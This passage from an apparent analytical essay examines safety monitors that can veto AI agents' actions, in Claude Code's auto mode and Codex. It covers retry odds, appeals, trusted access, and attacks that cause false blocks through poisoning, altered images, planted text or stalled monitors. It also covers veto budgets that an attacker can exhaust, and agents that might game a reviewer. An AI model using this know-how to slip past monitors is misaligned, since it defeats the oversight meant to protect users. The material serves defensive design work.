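For agents, retrying by another route is more useful. After blocking the deletion, the shop's software could let the agent propose something reversible, such as moving the table to cheaper storage. Trębacz and colleagues give some idea of how often this works. In their snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. They also report that Codex recovers from more than half of denials in OpenAI's internal use. A recovery limits the disruption if the blocked action was harmless, but it doesn't show that the action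 was harmful.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. Auto mode's full pipeline misses 17 percent of harmful actions. If an agent kept trying different versions of the same harmful action, and the classifier judged each one independently, the probability that at least one would get through would be about 43 percent within three tries (1 − 0.83³) and about 98 percent within twenty. In practice, the classifier will often reach the same verdict on similar actions, which lowers these figures, and a well-behaved agent won't keep trying.

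Auto mode therefore stops the agent and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic describes the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. An agent that mixes harmless actions with blocked ones may never reach three in a row, but it will eventually reach twenty. The limits also help with over-refusal. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4 percent of harmless actions, three in a row would almost never happen. When three do occur during harmless work, the classifier is probably wrong about the whole task, and the user can correct that more easily than the agent can by retrying.

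### Who may approve after a warning

If a human reviewer can lift a block, the monitor can only force a review. The subset guarantee still holds, as it does when the operator exempts protective actions, provided the action still needs its base permission. A careless reviewer can undo the protection the monitor adds, but cannot make the shop less safe than it was without the monitor.

The reviewer can be another model instead of a person. The second stage of auto mode's classifier lifts most of the first stage's blocks, and the simulated approver in Fayyazi and colleagues' experiment did the same job. But this gives a second model the power to approve an action after a warning. If its approval can also replace a missing base permission, as in auto mode, that model is a substitute approver.

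With trusted access, Anthropic makes the decision earlier, by verifying an organisation before giving its staff a model with fewer filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the models that security teams can apply for, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Trusted access exempts people, rather than individual actions, from some of the monitor's vetoes. Safeguards unrelated to their field still apply.

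Verification uses information that a classifier can't get from a request. The same question about a virus is less worrying from a vaccine laboratory than from an unknown account. But verification doesn't show that each later request is harmless, and a dishonest employee has the same access as an honest one. Verification can also reproduce the inequality Howard complained about. Anthropic's life sciences programme verifies organisations, so the filter would still apply to a student working alone.

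Another approach is to offer the result without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a company's own code and returns weaknesses and suggested patches. The user can't ask the model to write an attack, and a person must approve every patch. This gives security teams some of what the Fable filter had withheld, without anyone overriding a warning. Similarly, the shop could give its agent a tool that archives old tables, but no general permission to delete them. The monitor would then have fewer dangerous commands to check and would block fewer harmless ones by mistake.

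### Appealing against a warning without reasons

People usually appeal a decision by disputing the reasons for it. Someone blocked by a bare score has no reasons to dispute, but can still challenge the outcome. The developer can show that `orders_2019` is a duplicate, or that the accountants have agreed to its removal, without knowing why the monitor scored the deletion at 0.83. The person hearing the appeal should decide whether the deletion is harmful and authorised, and treat the score as one piece of evidence. At the earlier error rates, an action that triggers a warning has a 14 percent chance of being harmful, so a signed message from the accountants could easily outweigh the warning.

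This leaves the person whose work the monitor blocked to prove that it was harmless. That is reasonable for a deletion on a production database, where the developer should know what the table contains, but less reasonable when the person can't tell what set off the warning. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a user may be looking for the cause in a message that didn't trigger the warning.

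Telling users even the category of a warning helps. Fable now sends biology requests to Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, so a user can often work out which kind of classifier intervened. If Patro's request had gone to a model reserved for biology, Patro would at least have known to explain that the task was to translate code.

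Users can also change one word and try again, and Anthropic suggests editing a blocked message before retrying. If the request goes through without the word "virus", the user has learned something about the classifier. XSTest uses pairs of prompts in much the same way. But an attacker can learn from these edits too. Detailed reasons would also help attackers, so an operator may prefer to give a category and let a person see the rest.

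Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. As of September 2026, it charged for requests that its biology, distillation and AI development classifiers blocked before any output. The company says these classifiers have its lowest false-positive rates, but a user whose harmless question triggers one is still charged.

Anthropic's help pages for Fable and Opus offer a button for reporting mistaken blocks. The company uses the reports to improve the classifiers, which may help the next person with the same problem. The pages don't offer a review of the individual block, but users can rephrase the request, accept the weaker model's answer or apply for verified access. Those options may be enough for someone with a biology question, who can look for the answer elsewhere. But the shop's developer can't switch to another database and needs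 a decision on this particular table.

Whoever makes that decision must be able to overrule the monitor. In Codex, when a user approves an action after it has been denied, the action goes back to the same reviewer. If that reviewer has made a systematic error, the appeal is likely to fail for the same reason as the original request. A second review by the same model can correct a mistake caused by missing information, but it leaves the final decision to an untrusted monitor.

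The shop should also avoid using appeals to estimate how often its monitor is wrong. Of the 575 warnings in the earlier example, 495 were false alarms. If developers appeal against one false alarm in ten and win every time, the shop will record about 50 mistakes and miss the other 445. Investigating 60 warnings chosen at random would give a much better estimate, because about 52 of them would turn out to be false alarms. Appeals would still matter to the developers who made them, provided the answers came in time. An appeal about an old table can wait until the next morning, but one about rolling back payment software that is charging customers twice needs a faster answer.

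## How the power to block can be abused

People can also cause mistaken blocks on purpose. Many websites lock an account after several failed logins, to stop strangers from guessing the password. If the online shop's admin site does this after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the manager's username can lock the manager out by typing five wrong passwords. The rule keeps strangers out of the account, as intended, but it also lets them stop the manager from working.

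A monitor with a veto can create a denial channel, which is a way for someone to stop legitimate work by causing the monitor to issue vetoes. An outsider could plant text in a product review that makes the shop's monitor flag whatever the agent does after reading it. Someone who took over the monitor could make it flag anything, and a monitor with goals of its own could also flag legitimate work. An insider could interfere through the monitor's training data. For example, an accountant who dislikes the privacy officer's clean-up of old records might help label the data and mark every deletion of customer records as harmful.

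The outsider needs no access to the shop's systems, but has to find content that sets off the monitor and get the agent to read it. Whoever controls the monitor can block as many actions as they want, and can use those blocks to steer the agent towards a permitted action they prefer. The insider needs only ordinary authority over thresholds, rules or labels, and can defend every choice as caution.

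### Why abuse is hard to spot

Unexplained warnings help anyone who abuses the power to block, because a deliberately caused veto looks just like an ordinary false alarm. The fewer false alarms a monitor raises, the easier it is to notice extra vetoes. The shop's monitor in the earlier example raised an average of 495 false alarms over 10,000 proposals. If its errors are independent, that number will typically vary by about 22 in either direction, so twenty deliberate vetoes would go unnoticed. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the average would be about 40 and the typical variation about 6, so twenty extra vetoes would stand out.

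Even with a noisy monitor, the shop can detect abuse aimed at one person. If the privacy officer's tasks account for 100 of the harmless actions, the monitor would normally block about five of them. Twenty deliberate vetoes would raise that to about 25. A manager would see the difference by counting blocks separately for each person and type of work, but not by looking only at the overall rate.

The insider would find it harder to abuse the veto if the monitor had to give reasons. If an accountant writes a rule against deleting customer records, colleagues can read and dispute it. A few slanted labels in the training data are much harder to find, and the resulting vetoes contain no sign of them.

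### Attacks through false positives

Most research on attacking language-model safeguards has looked at how harmful requests get through. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) instead studies attackers who want to block other people's harmless requests. It assumes the attacker can change the prompt template, the standard text that the victim's software adds to each request. An attacker with full access to the parameters of Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier from Meta, could make it block over 97 percent of harmless requests with a short addition to the template. An attacker without that access could block between 51 and 87 percent, depending on where the addition appeared. The attack worked on GPT-4o less than 16 percent of the time.

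This attacker already has a lot of power, since someone who can edit the victim's software could break it. Zhang and colleagues answer that false refusals are harder to notice than a shutdown. They also tried corrupting the model itself with bad training examples. Ten examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57 percent of harmless requests, but GPT-4o refused only about 2 percent after similar training.

More recent attacks don't need access to the victim's computer. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless photographs in ways that people would not notice. An attacker could post such a picture online and wait for someone to use it in a request to an image service. Across four monitors, the altered pictures triggered false alarms in 78 to 84 percent of tests with simulated users, without the attacker knowing what the users would write. The attacker needed the monitor's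 parameters, which are public for open models.

Shi and colleagues could also choose which category of harm the monitor reported. For example, they could make it flag a harmless picture as violent. A category label therefore doesn't prove that a veto is genuine.

Outsiders can also corrupt a monitor through its updates. Anthropic's safeguards use a method called Rapid Response, in which a language model writes variations on newly discovered jailbreaks and the classifier trains on them. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this process with other companies' models and showed that specially prepared jailbreaks could insert harmless material into the training data, labeled as harmful. Eighteen prepared submissions were enough to corrupt 1 percent of the data.

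The attacks caused many false alarms, mostly on the subjects they targeted. After an attack aimed at questions about professional law, the classifier blocked 98 percent of harmless questions on that subject. After an attack aimed at the name ChatGPT, it blocked 95 percent of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT, but less than 12 percent of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. Without the attacks, the false alarm rate was close to zero. The experiment shows how an outsider could gain some of the power held by whoever controls a monitor, though it doesn't measure how well Anthropic's own classifiers would resist such attacks.

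Huang and colleagues point out that an operator is less likely to notice an attack on a narrow subject. If a broad attack makes false alarms intolerable, the operator may raise the threshold, which will let more harmful requests through. So an attacker who can only cause false alarms may still weaken the monitor's protection.

False alarms may even be easier to cause than misses. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) used misleading rebuttals to try to push four language models into misjudging whether posts were hateful. Under the strongest attack on one collection of posts, the models lost about 70 percent of their original accuracy on normal posts, compared with 23 percent on hateful posts. Judging posts is different from judging an agent's commands, so the shop's monitor may not have the same weakness.

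### When the monitor crashes or stalls

An attacker doesn't have to trigger a warning if the system also blocks actions when the monitor fails. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text in material that agents read, which made the agents' monitors take much longer to reach a verdict. One test used ten tasks on a shopping website:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Effect on the monitor's checks |
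|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 1.3 seconds per step on average |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 | 35 seconds per step on average |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 | The system blocked 34 of 55 actions |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 | One agent submitted a payment without review |

Each condition had only ten tasks, so the differences in completed tasks could be due to chance. The blocked actions and the unreviewed payment are clearer evidence of the problem.

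The attack can also affect people who never touch the planted text. In a system where several agents shared one monitor, a single check took more than 12 minutes, so the other agents waited about two minutes and throughput fell by 23 percent. In a software project, the text can stay in a file and slow down every later session that reads it, including other developers' sessions.

An attacker who can make the monitor fail can stop work if the system then blocks actions, or remove the veto if it allows them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins either way, which is true if one default covers every action. An operator can instead choose a default for each type of action, so that the attacker gets only the less harmful of the two outcomes.

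If an outage has nothing to do with whether an action is harmful, the chance of harm stays at *p*, and by the threshold formula, blocking is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*. In the earlier shop example, 1 percent of deletions are harmful and a mistaken block costs $20. So blocking during an outage is worthwhile for `orders_2019`, where a harmful deletion would cost $5,000, but not for the server log, where it would cost $500.

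Deliberate outages change this calculation. Suppose ordinary faults interrupt one check in 1,000, but an attacker manages to stall the monitor on one harmful deletion in ten. A timeout is then about 100 times as common for harmful deletions as for harmless ones, and it raises the chance of harm from 1 percent to about 50 percent. The shop should then block even the deletion of the server log. On the other hand, an attacker who wants to stop the shop's work will stall the monitor on harmless actions, which lowers the chance of harm after a timeout. Since the shop usually can't tell which attacker it faces, it should mainly consider whether the action can wait and whether anyone could undo it:

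| Action with base permission | Default during an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a production table | Block | The table can wait, and the loss may be permanent |
| Sending customer data outside the company | Block | Nobody can reliably get the data back |
| Running tests on the test copy | Allow | Little can go wrong, and a block holds up developers |
| Restoring the previous payment software | Allow | Customers keep losing money until it happens |

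Under the veto-only rule, allowing an action while the monitor is down leaves the shop with the protection it had before it installed the monitor. If the monitor instead replaces the usual approver, that protection is gone, so blocking is the safer default. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in auto mode denies an action when Anthropic's server is doing the review and returns no verdict, and it can end the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row.

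Agents also need to know the difference between a failure and a warning. OpenAI says Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Otherwise, the agent might abandon a good plan because of a slow server.

Human approvals can time out as well. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns about systems that run an action automatically if no reviewer answers in time, because someone could submit a dangerous request when nobody is on duty. It recommends rejecting requests that time out and passing them to somebody else.

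### Why a veto budget can fail

A veto budget, one defence against a hostile or broken monitor, limits how many vetoes the monitor may issue before someone reviews it. Coding agents already have similar limits, and users can't change the one in auto mode. In the current version of Codex, Auto-review ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues describe stopping after repeated denials as a way to keep the agent from gaming the reviewer, but the same rule also restricts a reviewer that denies too much.

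A monitor can stay within such a limit by spacing out its denials. Under Codex's rules, a hostile reviewer could deny nine of every 50 requests for as long as the turn lasted, provided it never denied three in a row. If it used those denials only on the work it was targeting, it could do a lot of damage without triggering the limit.

A bigger problem is that an outsider who can cause false alarms could disable the veto by using up the budget, which the shop introduced to prevent excessive blocking. Suppose the shop honours the monitor's first 20 vetoes each day and ignores the rest. If the outsider triggers 20 false alarms in the morning, a harmful deletion with base permission would run in the afternoon even if the monitor flagged it. If harmful actions are spread evenly over the day and the budget runs out a tenth of the way through, the share of them that the monitor's vetoes stop falls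 from 80 percent to 8 percent.

A noisy monitor can use up its vetoes without an attacker. If it wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless actions, 20 vetoes will last for about 400 of them.

The shop could instead hand decisions to a person when the budget runs out, as auto mode does. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, so an attacker who used up the budget might then face a weaker check.

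Stopping the work, as Codex does, keeps the protection but makes denial of service easy, since an attacker only has to trigger three vetoes in a row to end the agent's turn. Claude Code used to end the run when it reached its limit if there was no user to consult. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue, which limits the disruption to the actions the classifier flags.

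A better budget would trigger a review of the monitor without cancelling its vetoes on irreversible actions. Until the review was finished, the shop could let routine work continue but keep blocking production deletions. It could also keep a separate count for each source of content, so that one hostile web page couldn't use up the budget for everything else. This gives up some protection on routine work, and an attacker could still delay the deletions.

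### A second check

The shop could also require a second monitor to confirm each veto. Suppose each monitor flags 80 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to flag an action would cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 5 to 0.25 percent, but it would raise the share of harmful actions that get through from 20 to 36 percent.

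An attack on one monitor may also work on the other. Zhang and colleagues found that text prepared for Llama Guard 3 succeeded 66 percent of the time against Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7 percent against GPT-4o. This suggests using models from different families, though that may not help against stalling. Text that Zhou and colleagues prepared on one open model made eight others, from several companies, generate 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as usual.

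Giving the second monitor different information would be safer. The first could read the agent's whole session, while the second saw only the proposed command and the current state of the database. Text planted in a product review would then not reach the second monitor directly. But that monitor would miss harm that depends on the conversation, such as changing a table the user had asked the agent to leave alone. Its disagreement therefore shouldn't automatically lift the first monitor's veto.

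### Checking where the content came from

Operators can try to keep text from outsiders from reaching the monitor. Anthropic does this by leaving tool results out of the requests that Claude Code sends to its classifier, which gives the classifier less context. But the classifier still reads the project's file of standing instructions, so anyone who can edit that file may be able to influence the classifier.

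The shop could keep the outside text but test its effect. If the monitor flags a deletion, the software could run the monitor again without the product reviews and web pages. If the warning disappears, the outside text probably caused it. The warning could still be right, because an attacker may have used the same text to persuade the agent to propose the deletion. Lifting the veto automatically would give up protection against prompt injections. Holding the deletion for a person to review keeps that protection but adds a delay.

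Checking who sent the request isn't enough either. In the attack Shi and colleagues describe, a legitimate user uploads the altered picture in good faith. The service would need to know where the picture originally came from, and users often don't know that.

If a monitor learns from new attacks, the operator should also check who supplied the training examples, and could limit how many come from any one source. Before releasing each new version, the operator could test it on harmless requests, subject by subject, because an attack on one subject may hardly change the overall false-alarm rate. But these precautions take time, and the old version will keep missing the new jailbreaks until the update is ready.

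### Logs and temporary blocks

A log lets the shop look for patterns across vetoes. For each veto, the log should record the proposed action, the score and threshold, the version of the monitor, the content the monitor read and whose work the veto stopped. It should also record who changed the rules, the labels or the threshold. The shop could then check whether the monitor began blocking the privacy officer's deletions soon after the accountant helped retrain it.

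Existing tools keep some of this information. Codex stores transcripts of Auto-review's decisions on the user's computer by default. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, but Anthropic notes that the list omits those blocked because the classifier's response was unreadable or because a separate safety check refused the classifier's request. An auditor who relied on the list would miss work that stopped because the monitor had failed.

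Keeping a log doesn't weaken protection against harm, since every veto still stands. But it can't restore the time people have lost, and it is useless if nobody reads it. An insider who can edit the log can hide the evidence, so the people who set the thresholds shouldn't control it. A leaked log could help outsiders learn what sets off the monitor.

Temporary blocks limit the damage sooner. Many websites unlock an account after a few minutes, which still slows down someone guessing passwords but keeps a stranger from locking the owner out for long with a single attempt. The shop could let a block on `orders_2019` last until the next morning and then send the decision to a person, who could release the deletion or extend the block. The deletion must not run just because the time is up, or an attacker would only have to wait.

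This turns a veto into a delayed human review, which is weaker if the reviewer is careless. Too many alerts can also wear reviewers down, as Turan's model illustrates.

How long a block lasts should depend on how much harm waiting would cause. A deletion can wait overnight, but a block on restoring the payment software should reach an engineer within minutes. The engineer's decision also has to be final for that action, or a hostile monitor could block the action again as soon as the engineer released it.
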